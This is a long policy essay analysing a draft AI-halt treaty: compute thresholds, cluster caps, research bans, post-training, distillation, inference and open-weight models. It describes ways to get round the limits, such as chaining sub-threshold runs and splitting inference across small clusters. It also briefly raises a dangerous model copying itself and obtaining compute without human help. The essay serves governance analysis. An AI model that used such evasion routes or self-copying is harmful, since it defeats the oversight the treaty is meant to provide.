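On monitored clusters, though, a veto would do less damage than the table suggests. Both American and Chinese inspectors have to approve every run above 10^22 FLOP, and the draft sets no conditions on a refusal. If China vetoed a lower limit, American inspectors could still refuse all runs above the level Washington thought safe. The technical body could also pause a whole class of runs. Either side could therefore block a run it thought might be fatal, though a treaty might not survive long if each kept refusing the other's projects.

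No such safeguard exists for small clusters. Runs on 16 unmonitored chips, or below 10^22 FLOP, need no approval, so a veto on changing those limits leaves the old ones fully in force. Inspectors are also least able to see these runs.

As Scher and colleagues argue, requiring consensus stops governments from relaxing the limits under short-term pressure. But a limit written as a fixed number grows weaker whenever training becomes more efficient, so a country that wants a looser limit only has to block agreement on lowering it. Drafters could reverse this by having the limit fall on a schedule unless the Council agreed to stop it, though the limit would become needlessly strict if progress slowed. The draft contains no such schedule. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act also lacks an automatic formula, although it provides for updates to its compute threshold.

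### What evidence would justify a change?

Measurements would strengthen the Director-General's case, and Article XIII is meant to supply them. It lets the technical body test any declared model trained within the limits. The results are supposed to show whether the training limits, the cluster cap and the bounds of permitted research need revision.

Models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are the most useful for measuring how much more efficient training has become. Testers could run the same tests every year and plot each model's ability against its training compute. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP does as well as last year's models at 3 × 10^23, the compute needed for that level of ability has fallen by a factor of three. The Director-General could then propose cutting the limits by the same factor.

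This would be much better data than researchers have now. Public estimates of the catch-up rate rely on guesses about how much compute companies used, and on benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. The technical body would see the code and the data, know the number of operations, and be able to keep its tests secret. It would also have to share everything it learned with the US and Chinese governments, so a government that vetoed a change would at least have the same figures as its rival.

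According to the draft, these tests would keep the technical body only "(somewhat) up to date". Monitored runs may use only approved techniques, so the tests show how efficient those techniques are but reveal little about the methods a hidden project might be using. If inspectors do find a banned method in a monitored run, it is because somebody was careless.

Inspectors might get around this by testing a banned method themselves after a whistleblower or a raid reveals it. The technical body can authorise exceptions to the limits for safety evaluations, and such a test might qualify. It would need runs of different sizes, because the advantage of some methods grows with scale.

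Even good tests on harmless models can show only how fast the compute requirement falls for abilities those models have, not how much compute a dangerous ability requires in the first place. To say when a limit of 10^24 FLOP becomes dangerous, someone has to extrapolate to an ability that no permitted model should reach. A government that wants to veto a change to the limit can always dispute that extrapolation in good faith.

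### The surveillance objection

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the general argument that dangerous technology calls for intrusive policing. He hypothesises that at some level of technological development, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it changes how it governs itself. He argues that states today can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing highly illegal things, or solve the worst problems of cooperation among themselves. Because people have many different aims, somebody will eventually use a sufficiently destructive invention if it is easy enough to make.

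A home computer able to train a catastrophic model would be an invention of this kind. Bostrom concludes that there is a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh. He told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but describes what a general ability to prevent such disasters would require. Cherwell also recounts a conversation in which he described "freedom tags", worn like necklaces, with cameras that would send data to centres for AI systems to monitor.

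*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the hypothesis's premises, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that it isn't clear we must assume technology will keep developing. The first point is weaker for AI than for a bomb, because a developer could build a dangerous system by accident while hoping to profit from it. Scher and colleagues wrote their agreement partly to prevent such accidents. The second point matters more here, since the cluster cap needs to keep falling only if people keep making training more efficient.

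In his 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of *The Closing Window*) objects to long halts. He distinguishes moratoriums that soon ended, such as the voluntary 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, from those that governments later turned into indefinite legal bans. He thinks an indefinite pause on AI is somewhat plausible, much worse than a brief one, and probably harmful overall. Readers argued with him about whether campaigning for a pause adds to the risk of totalitarianism. One agreed that an indefinite pause is the wrong goal but denied that a general campaign for a pause carries much of that risk. Barnett replied that his essay was mainly against advocating an indefinite pause, and that a brief one might be beneficial.

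His distinction fits the arithmetic of the cluster cap. Even if the compute requirement has already fallen to 10^24 FLOP when a halt begins, the cap takes two and a half years to fall below one H100 at the low catch-up rate. A halt of a year or two could therefore end before the police had to look for single chips, though not if the requirement falls much faster. But MIRI's agreement has no end date, and its drafters expect the halt might have to last decades.

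### Does MIRI's reply cover home computers?

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse parts of their agreement, such as centralised AI hardware, monitored training and the tracking of researchers, but they argue that the alternative is worse. Without a treaty, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight. If its builders managed to control it, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power, and others might never be able to remove them.

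They add that many of these powers already exist. The American government conducts extensive surveillance, including of its own people, controls exports of sensitive technology, inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research. If a government needed new powers, lawmakers could define them narrowly, make their use transparent and put them under the control of several countries.

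This reply is reasonable for the agreement as drafted, at least to someone who thinks superintelligence may be near. The cap of 16 H100s affects few private individuals, and the government inspectors who work inside American nuclear plants and slaughterhouses are a fair precedent for inspectors in data centres. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming would see new powers with no benefit to offset them, but that disagreement is more about AI than about policing.

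How soon home computers would matter depends on the catch-up rate. Suppose a good home computer runs at a fifth of the speed of an H100. In two years it could perform about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. A training requirement that starts at 10^24 FLOP would fall to that level in four years at 3× a year, or in just under two at 10×. One that starts at 10^27 would take about ten years at 3× and five at 10×. Unless progress in training methods slows sharply or stops, a halt lasting decades would last long enough for home computers to matter.

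Little of MIRI's reply would still apply by then. The precedents for inspection concern licensed businesses, not what people compute at home. Lawmakers can't define a power narrowly if it has to cover a machine that millions of households own. MIRI could still argue that superintelligence is worse than surveillance, but if a single dangerous model could kill everyone, that argument would justify almost any amount of surveillance, including Bostrom's cameras.

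Scher and colleagues reject that conclusion because they think monitoring consumer computers would be wrong even if it were possible. Their answer to the charge of authoritarianism therefore depends on the compute requirement never falling that far, which their restrictions on research are meant to prevent.

Future officials might weigh the matter differently. An official who believed that the next unregistered computer could end the world would have a strong motive to keep lowering the cluster cap, and the draft treaty sets no minimum. The Director-General could lower the cap to any level for thirty days, and the United States and China could then make the change permanent. The drafters could turn their moral view into a rule by forbidding any cap below, say, one H100, but they would have to accept that the treaty can't prevent dangerous training once a chip of that size is enough.

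## Could restricting research stop the limits from falling?

Better methods would keep making AI more capable even under a fixed limit on compute, so Scher and colleagues want the treaty to restrict research too. They write that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they are not excited about it, but they think it is necessary to keep the limits from falling to the level of home computers.

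Scher and colleagues also worry that someone might get an approach to AI other than deep learning (the training of large networks) to work, which lower limits might not solve. They expect that such an approach would need far less computation, and they say their agreement would not withstand its success. They also point out that people learn from much less data than current models do, and take this as a sign that much more efficient methods remain to be found.

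### What the draft would forbid

Article VIII restricts four kinds of research: better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training over many small sites or otherwise evading the limits, advances in manufacturing AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. Chip design is on the list partly because a data centre with efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide.

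Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities. A division of the treaty's technical body sorts restricted research into "controlled" work, which may continue under monitoring, and "banned" work. States may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research.

The draft limits monitored runs to a whitelist of approved techniques, which stops people from using a new method in those runs even if Article VIII fails to stop them from finding it. Inspectors can enforce the whitelist by reading code at declared sites, without questioning anyone about their work. The whitelist also removes much of the commercial reason to look for better methods, because no law-abiding company could use one in a large run until the technical body approved it.

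A lot of research uses less than 10^22 FLOP, though. Article VIII still applies at that scale, but inspectors don't check the code, so they would mostly learn of a violation from the people involved.

Article IX therefore requires each state to set up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explains what is restricted and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organisations such as former AI companies. Anyone who makes a forbidden discovery by accident would report it through a secure channel. The proposal also cites a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs, since the agreement would put many AI researchers out of work.

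How practical this is depends on how many people the agencies would have to follow. The contributor lists for six leading models add up to 2,708 names, which Scher and colleagues rounded up to about 5,000 to allow for companies that publish no such lists. They think a few hundred of these people are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues used such figures to estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of able researchers. But the lower counts cover the people who build the largest models on very large clusters, and more people could probably find a modest improvement using a small cluster.

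### Would a cap on computing slow research by itself?

If researchers need a lot of computing power to find better methods, limits on chips would slow them down and a ban on research would matter less. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested this on past discoveries. He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier versions they were based on. For each innovation, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips the researchers had used.

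Many of the innovations took little computation to develop. All the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on eight chips that together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. The largest cluster that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, 16 H100s, could repeat them in 42 minutes at full speed. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers can check without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips. The experiments for ZeRO, a technique for splitting a model across processors, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

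Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. About half used no more hardware than the equivalent of eight H100s, and about half used no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The draft's hardware cap is twice as high as the one in his example. Its training limits also apply to each run, while his cap on operations covers all the experiments in a paper.

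The number of operations used to develop each innovation has grown 2.5× a year (95% interval 1.9× to 3.4×), and the amount of hardware used has grown 2.1× a year, leaving out the nine innovations that needed almost no computation. If this continued until 2028, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, far more than an unmonitored cluster could supply. But researchers tend to use the chips they have, so the trend may reflect AI companies' growing wealth more than the computing a discovery requires.

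Barnett's estimates of the compute needed for innovations are biased in both directions. He counted only the experiments that researchers reported, which leaves out failed attempts and many of the later tests at larger scale. But researchers with fewer chips could have stopped bad experiments sooner or let good ones run for longer. He also left out post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI. He gave every innovation equal weight, although Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gain they could explain to the transformer. The transformer was also among the discoveries on his list that took the least compute, which strengthens his conclusion.

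A commenter on the 2023 forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that such figures don't reflect how research works. If computing had stayed as expensive as it was in 2011, the commenter says, most later innovations would never have appeared. Researchers would have spent their time on small adjustments of no lasting value because they could not have afforded the trial and error that papers leave out, and nobody would have believed results from tiny experiments. Another commenter recalls that DeepMind tried about 17 configurations of AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, before one worked.

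The 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data supports this view. An influential 2020 paper had recommended too little data, a mistake that later work traced partly to the paper's small experiments. The field followed this recommendation until someone ran larger experiments.

According to a reply in the same discussion, software research needs many small runs, and chip restrictions as usually proposed don't block those. I find this objection hard to answer if a treaty doesn't also ban research.

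A data centre with 100,000 H100s could do a hundred runs just below 10^22 FLOP in under three hours, and none of them would need approval. Former AI companies would have plenty of computing power for research if the law allowed it.

### Can researchers replace compute?

A hidden group with 16 chips, by contrast, would have to make up for its lack of computing with better thinking. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far that is possible. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that time, computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies respond by buying much more computing per employee, this suggests that one can replace the other.

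The elasticity of substitution measures how well researchers and compute can replace each other. A value above 1 means they can do so fairly well, and a value of 0 means extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute. Whitfill and Wu's first model gives an estimate of 2.58. Their second model assumes that research progress depends on how many experiments a company can run near the size of its best AI models. Those experiments required more compute as the AI models grew, and the estimate falls to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

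The available data don't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments. A wrong ratio would matter little if it stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that a changing ratio could invalidate the second result in particular.

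If the second model is right, the treaty's protection depends on the size of the training run that the hidden group is trying to make possible. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP a year, which is enough for half of one experiment at 10^24 FLOP or 50 experiments at 10^22 FLOP. A shortage of chips would therefore hold back secret research while dangerous models still take a lot of compute to train, but it would hold back that research much less once they take little.

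### Would efficiency keep rising as fast?

The measured catch-up rates come from years when companies published many of their methods, bought more chips every year and kept releasing stronger models that others could learn from. A treaty would end much of this. A hidden project could still use published methods and existing models, but it would have no new, stronger models to learn from.

Growth in research effort probably matters most. Cunningham and colleagues use a standard economic model in which the speed of progress depends on research effort and on how much people have already discovered. Efficiency has grown about 3× a year, and they assume that research effort (staff and computing combined) has grown about as fast. At these rates, their model implies that progress slows if effort stops growing, because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

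One can use their numbers to estimate by how much. Suppose that twice the effort finds improvements twice as fast. If effort stays at a fraction s of today's level, efficiency after t years has grown by a factor of

(1 + 1.1 × s × t)^r

where 1.1 is the natural logarithm of 3, and r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. At 3× a year r is 1, and at 10× a year it is about 2.1.

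| Research effort | Gain in 10 years, if efficiency now grows 3× a year | Gain in 10 years, if efficiency now grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 3× a year | 59,000× | 10 billion× |
| Stays at today's level | 12× | 180× |
| Falls to a tenth of today's level | 2.1× | 4.7× |

Most of the slowdown comes from ending the growth in research effort, even before any research is banned. A ban still makes a large difference to the cluster cap. Once the compute requirement has reached 10^24 FLOP, a 12-fold efficiency gain would require cutting the cap from 16 H100s to 1.3, while a 2.1-fold gain would require cutting it to 7.6. But even with a ban that removed nine-tenths of research, the cap would have to fall below the size of one eight-chip server within ten years.

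These figures are rough because the two growth rates come from different periods and the model treats staff and computing as a single quantity. Researchers working in parallel also duplicate each other's work, so halving their number may slow progress by less than half. If the speed of progress rises only with the square root of effort, a tenth of today's effort gives 7.5× in ten years at the lower rate, instead of 2.1×.

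Research effort might keep growing under a treaty without a research ban. If companies could no longer train larger models, better methods would be the main way left to improve their products, and they might move staff and chips from training into research. This is the best argument for adding the ban, or at least the whitelist.

Progress in efficiency might also slow because a treaty would keep training runs small. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growing compute, more than the passing of time, may explain most measured progress, since the compute budgets of notable models grew about 4.1× a year. In the extreme case, which Cunningham and colleagues model, better methods help only up to a level set by the available compute, so capability eventually stops rising once compute stops growing. They also consider that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected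 to do large runs, in which case a treaty would lead them to look for methods suited to small ones. Barnett's 2025 paper predicts the same effect from strict caps, and such methods would suit a hidden project.

### When AI systems do the research

Interviews and employment records can't reveal research done by AI systems. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett writes that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could automate the work.

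AI companies already report large effects. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of their claims:

- Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that its Claude models made them about four times as productive, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high.
- In Anthropic's comparison of decisions about AI research, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models.
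- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

All of these come from companies describing their own products. Company reports also show models doing well on optimisation problems with a clear score but badly on complex debugging.

Economists mostly ask whether such help could make progress accelerate without more staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index, about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They get 9% per point by taking the fourfold estimate at face value and spreading it over the 16 points gained since early 2025, and they think the figure is rising. Tadepalli, writing in October 2026, finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of his simulations.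 His model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, so it may overstate the chance of acceleration.

A treaty would interrupt this feedback, since each round depends on training a better model. Existing models would remain, though, and could weaken the research ban even without any acceleration. Suppose the ban cuts the number of researchers to a tenth, but AI makes each remaining researcher four times as productive. Research effort is then 40% of today's level, and at the 3× rate, ten years bring a gain of 5.4× instead of 2.1×.

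Having few chips would still limit a hidden group's research. Sixteen H100s can run one of the largest published models, but they can't run experiments at the same time. The group could rent access to a model elsewhere and keep its own chips for experiments, though the provider might notice what the group was asking the model to do. If experiments are essential, even an AI researcher that never needs rest would spend much of its time waiting for results.

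Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence. That judgement is now over a year old, and a treaty signed today would start with much stronger models in circulation. The later a research ban begins, the less it can rely on monitoring human researchers, because the models already in circulation could do more of the research themselves.

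### Drawing the line

Article VIII covers methods that would "significantly" raise capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computation needed. A researcher often can't know beforehand whether an idea will do either. The exemption for applications doesn't solve this, because general methods often come out of specific work. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, tested the design mainly on translation. So did the researchers who introduced byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting up text that is also on Barnett's list. Translation software would presumably count as a permitted application under the treaty.

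Restricting research would also be difficult because much of the past gain in efficiency may have come from better training text, and Article VIII doesn't mention data. Officials could treat a new way of filtering text as a training method, but they couldn't sensibly ban sorting good text from bad, which publishers and search engines also do.

The ban on publishing and teaching raises free speech concerns. The proposal's main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret from the moment of its creation, even by a private citizen. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. AI would be harder to keep secret than nuclear weapons were, since companies and universities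 around the world already know most of the methods.

Cryptography is a closer comparison. The US government treated it as a military technology under its export rules until 1996 and placed secrecy orders on hundreds of related patents. Those controls held back private use for a time, but encryption is now in every web browser. The case suggests that a government can slow a field of mathematics with commercial uses, but gives little reason to think it can do so for decades.

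Scher and colleagues hope the research ban would do negligible damage outside AI, though they accept that it may have to be fairly broad within AI. Even if officials chose well which research to ban, some benefits would be lost, because a method that makes general models cheaper to train may also make a medical model cheaper to train, and the treaty would block both uses.

### Secret programmes

A government that breaks the treaty could hide its researchers more easily than a company could. Barnett points out that states that won't let foreigners into their military data centres may be just as unwilling to open classified research programmes to them. Rivals would worry about such programmes whether or not they existed. Researchers might also move to countries that refuse to cooperate.

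The draft's interviews would be of limited help, because the draft allows the researcher's own government to oversee them to prevent misconduct. A scientist in a secret state programme might therefore have to answer foreign interviewers in front of an official who wants the programme kept secret. Offers of asylum for whistleblowers partly make up for this.

Restrictions on research are easier to enforce because there are few top researchers. If a government recruited a hundred of them, their colleagues would probably notice that they had stopped publishing or changed jobs. But Scher and colleagues concede that a project on a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Limits on compute also work worst against such projects.

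### Fewer chips to find, more people to watch

The ban would probably reduce the total work of enforcement for as long as people do most of the research. Monitoring 5,000 researchers, or even 70,000, is a much smaller task than monitoring millions of home computers, and slower progress would delay the need to monitor those computers. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

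The restrictions that are easiest to enforce would provide much of the benefit. Governments know who the large AI companies are, they fund much university research, and inspectors can check code at declared sites against the whitelist. Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to obey the law, and suggest that states start by restricting funding and publication. These steps could end most open research without requiring interviews with thousands of scientists, although limits on publication would still restrict speech.

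Finding the few people who continued the research in secret would take informants, interviews and surveillance. The number of people worth watching would grow as AI tools reduced the skill required. If those tools eventually did most of the research, the police would have to look for the chips running them, and many of those chips could be in clusters too small for inspectors to find reliably.

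## What does a limit on training compute miss?

A limit on training compute counts the operations used to train a new model, but people can also gain capability in other ways. They can train an existing model further, train a small model on a stronger one's outputs (distillation), or spend more computing on each answer. Someone with a few servers and a capable published model can therefore cause harm without a large training run.

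### How much does post-training add?

A model's main training run gives it general knowledge, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, use tools or reason at length. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an account of the release by the Italian technology firm noze, reports that Z.ai used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and said that "every gain comes from post-training". Z.ai was describing its own product, but GLM-5.3 later led all open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

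The wider trend is similar. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's general capability index has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. Developers produce reasoning models through post-training, but these models also use more compute when they run, so the difference reflects both.

Post-training can take a lot of computing. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, and 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2, released that December. If the second model continued from the first, DeepSeek added about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, would need more than nine months at full speed to do that much. The cluster's limited memory would be another obstacle. But light post-training doesn't need a large cluster,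 because people can train a small set of added parameters and leave the original ones unchanged, which takes far less memory and computing.

A limit on the main run still restricts what post-training can achieve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares base models with the best post-trained models built on the same amount of compute. How much post-training helps depends on the task, but the best performance it can reach rises consistently with pre-training compute. However, when the paper separates benchmark scores into underlying factors, only the main factor rises clearly with compute. A dangerous skill that depended on one of the other factors might not need a large main run, so a treaty that limits only the main run could miss it.

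### The separate limit for existing models

Scher and colleagues cap post-training of existing models at a lower level, 10^23 FLOP, because nobody can take back the weights that developers have already published. The draft counts any further training of a model made before the agreement as post-training, so a developer can't avoid the lower cap by calling the work something else.

By Epoch AI's figures, the limit would have prohibited the step from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to DeepSeek-V3.2 if DeepSeek did it in one run. But the limit applies to each run separately, and the draft has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^22 FLOP, stop, and start another run from the result. At a monitored site, inspectors would have to approve each run and could refuse. On 16 unmonitored H100s, each run would take about 66 days, and no inspector would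 notice the sequence.

The draft could instead give each model a lifetime budget for post-training. That would work for a model that one company keeps private. But once a model is published, thousands of people may modify copies and pass them on, and an inspector who finds a copy can't easily tell how much training it has had.

### Copying a stronger model

The draft's training limits don't count most of the computing that distillation uses, because it is inference. Suppose a developer wants to train a model that uses 3 billion parameters for each token, on 10 billion tokens written by a stronger model. At six operations per parameter per token, the training takes 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, which 16 H100s at full speed could do in a little over three hours. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token. If the stronger model uses 40 billion parameters for each token, writing the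 training text takes 8 × 10^20 FLOP, over four times as much as the training. The developer can generate the text in about a week on the same 16 chips, or buy it from a company that runs the stronger model.

Distillation can move existing abilities into models small enough to run on hardware that no treaty would monitor. It can also pass on some of the abilities of a model whose owner never released the weights. Distillation alone can't create a new level of danger, because a copy doesn't surpass the model it learned from. How much developers gain from distillation is hard to measure, because they rarely say whose outputs they used and because the gains are hard to separate from those of better data and methods.

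The draft treaty lists data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, so its technical body could leave distillation off the whitelist. But the whitelist applies only to runs above 10^22 FLOP, and the example uses far less.

### Spending more on each answer

People can also get better results from a model without changing its parameters, by letting it reason for longer, having it try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt, or running several copies together. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate AI at the point of use, notes that this sometimes takes as much compute as a small training run. It concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. Training compute still matters, since the best post-trained models improve with more of it, but the study is right that an inspector can no longer tell what a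 model can do from the number of training operations.

A published model can already do serious harm on a cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. At the rental prices behind the draft, $1,000 pays for 16 H100s for less than a day. Such an attack is still far from the catastrophe that the drafters fear.

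Harder tasks may need much more computing, as Shah argued in the debate over MIRI's catch-up estimate, but inference also gets cheaper quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls 5 to 10 times a year for frontier models. At that rate, a task that needed $1 million of inference would cost $100,000 to $200,000 a year later. Some of that fall comes from competition between sellers and other economic forces, and some from better hardware. Neither helps someone with a fixed set of hidden chips. Better methods alone lower the price about 3× a year. Even if the cluster cap prevented dangerous inference at first, it would weaken each year for the same reason that a training limit does.

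### Would dangerous inference need a large cluster?

Barnett suggests that if reaching a dangerous level of capability takes a lot of inference, it may be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

By a rough estimate, a small cluster can run hundreds of copies of a model at once. Suppose 16 H100s run a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token, at a tenth of the chips' peak speed. They produce about 20,000 tokens a second, enough for 400 copies each writing 50 tokens a second, provided that the chips have enough memory for all the conversations. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could run about 2.5 million copies. Inspectors would therefore probably detect a project that needed millions of copies but miss one that needed a few hundred.

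Heavy inference is also easier to split up than training. Separate attempts at a problem don't need fast connections between the machines working on them, so a group could divide the work among several small clusters. The draft prohibits this, because it counts chips as one cluster if their owner has networked them to perform workloads together. But there would be little traffic between the sites to reveal the arrangement. Scher and colleagues suggest using low-bandwidth cables in data centres so that chips can run models but not train them, which works because inference needs so little communication.

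Barnett's counterpoint is therefore strong for dangers that might take millions of copies of a model, such as automating a whole field of AI research. It is weak for dangers such as a cyberattack, which a single copy might be able to plan.

### How close are published models to the frontier?

How much this matters depends on which models people can already download. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its index. Four months may be an underestimate, because at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, closed models take nearly seven months to gain eight points.

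Other measurements mostly give longer lags:

- AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, trailed closed models by four to seven months on hacking tasks. For earlier open-weight models it had measured six to ten months.
- CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.
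- Epoch AI's October 2026 figure for hacking ability, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model, is six to seven months.

The forum post *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Adjusting Epoch AI's four-month figure by that factor gives nearly eight months, so four to eight months is a reasonable range. If a closed model turned out to be dangerous, governments would have about that long before someone published an equivalent model, unless they stopped developers from publishing.

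Models that run at home are further behind. In August 2025, according to a copy of its article on the Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI found that a gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers more often tune small models for particular benchmarks. More recent scores suggest that the range still holds. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, has 35 billion parameters, which is small enough for such a card. It scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a frontier model when Google released it 11 months before Qwen, scored 144.6. Qwen's score is for the version that Alibaba hosts and has an uncertainty range of 141 to 151.

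Developers have made models cheaper to run partly by using more compute to train smaller ones. Epoch AI reports that recent open-weight models used 20 times more data per parameter than would give the best result for a given amount of training compute. A limit on training compute would discourage this, because a developer close to the limit would get more capability from a larger model trained on less data.

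A treaty signed now would leave existing models in circulation. Epoch AI's list includes several open-weight models trained with 4 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, well above the draft's limit. For a while, the most capable AI outside monitored sites would be a model that anyone could have downloaded legally before the treaty, rather than one trained in secret. Kimi K2.5, for example, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If training efficiency improved 3× a year, anyone limited to the draft's threshold would need to wait about 19 months to train an equally capable model, or about nine months if it improved 10× a year.

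### What changes once a dangerous model exists

A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett therefore concludes that preventing the training of dangerous models is much easier than containing them afterwards. Once someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, enforcement has to cover every cluster able to run it.

A leaked model can make small clusters dangerous overnight, without any further gain in training efficiency. The largest published models take up about a terabyte, which fits in the memory of 13 H100s. If a treaty polices only clusters of 10,000 chips or more and a dangerous model of that size leaks, the smallest cluster of concern shrinks from 10,000 chips to 13, a factor of nearly 800. Efficiency gains would take about six years to have the same effect at 3× a year, or almost three years at 10×.

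MIRI's draft would do better because it covers clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, but the 13 chips needed are still below that cap. Storing each parameter in half the space would reduce the number needed to seven, usually with some loss of quality. Inspectors at the declared sites now need only distinguish training from inference. They would then also have to check that nobody was running the dangerous model or using a permitted model for prohibited work. Scher and colleagues consider this much harder than checking whether someone is training a new model. AI companies already look for users who want help with biological weapons, but the drafters don't know how comprehensive that monitoring is.

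Even if the developer deleted the dangerous model, it couldn't prove to a rival government that no copy remained. Barnett notes that even with tamper-proof logs of the whole training run, somebody might have extracted the weights by measuring the hardware's physical behaviour, which would be easier for the developer than for any outside spy. Surveillance that starts after the model is discovered can't rule out that a copy was removed earlier. He concludes that creating such a model should at least lead to continued surveillance of the developer and monitoring of its inference, and that even this may not be enough.

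If only a small group has received the weights, police might still stop the weights from spreading further, but they couldn't be sure of succeeding. After a public release, Barnett thinks preventing people from running the model could become effectively impossible. The worst case is a dangerous model that can obtain computing power and copy itself without human help. He cites a RAND report on extreme responses, including shutting down the global internet and using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. The pulses might fail too, since some data centres are shielded against them.

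A strict training limit therefore protects against more than the first use of a dangerous model. If the limit is set too high, even briefly, lowering it later may not correct the mistake.

### Could thresholds count more than training?

Pistillo and Villalobos identify four ways for a developer to get round a training threshold, one of which is to use unusually large amounts of inference. Existing laws do little to prevent this. *Beyond Training*, which cites their work, proposes keeping training thresholds as a first filter and adding separate rules for inference. According to Ansari, regulators who can't independently check reported training compute also can't tell whether developers have avoided a threshold through distillation or fine-tuning.

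Counting post-training is practical because it uses the same kind of operations as the main run, so inspectors can measure both in the same way. For existing models, a separate limit like the one in MIRI's draft makes more sense than a combined total that includes the training of any earlier model they were built on. With a combined limit of 10^24 FLOP, even a hobbyist's smallest change to a published model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, because the model would already be over the limit.

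Distillation is harder to count fairly. Counting the operations used to generate the training text would change little, since in the example they came to less than a thousandth of the limit. Counting the operations used to train the stronger model would catch every distilled model, but it would also catch anyone who trained on web pages that happened to include the stronger model's output.

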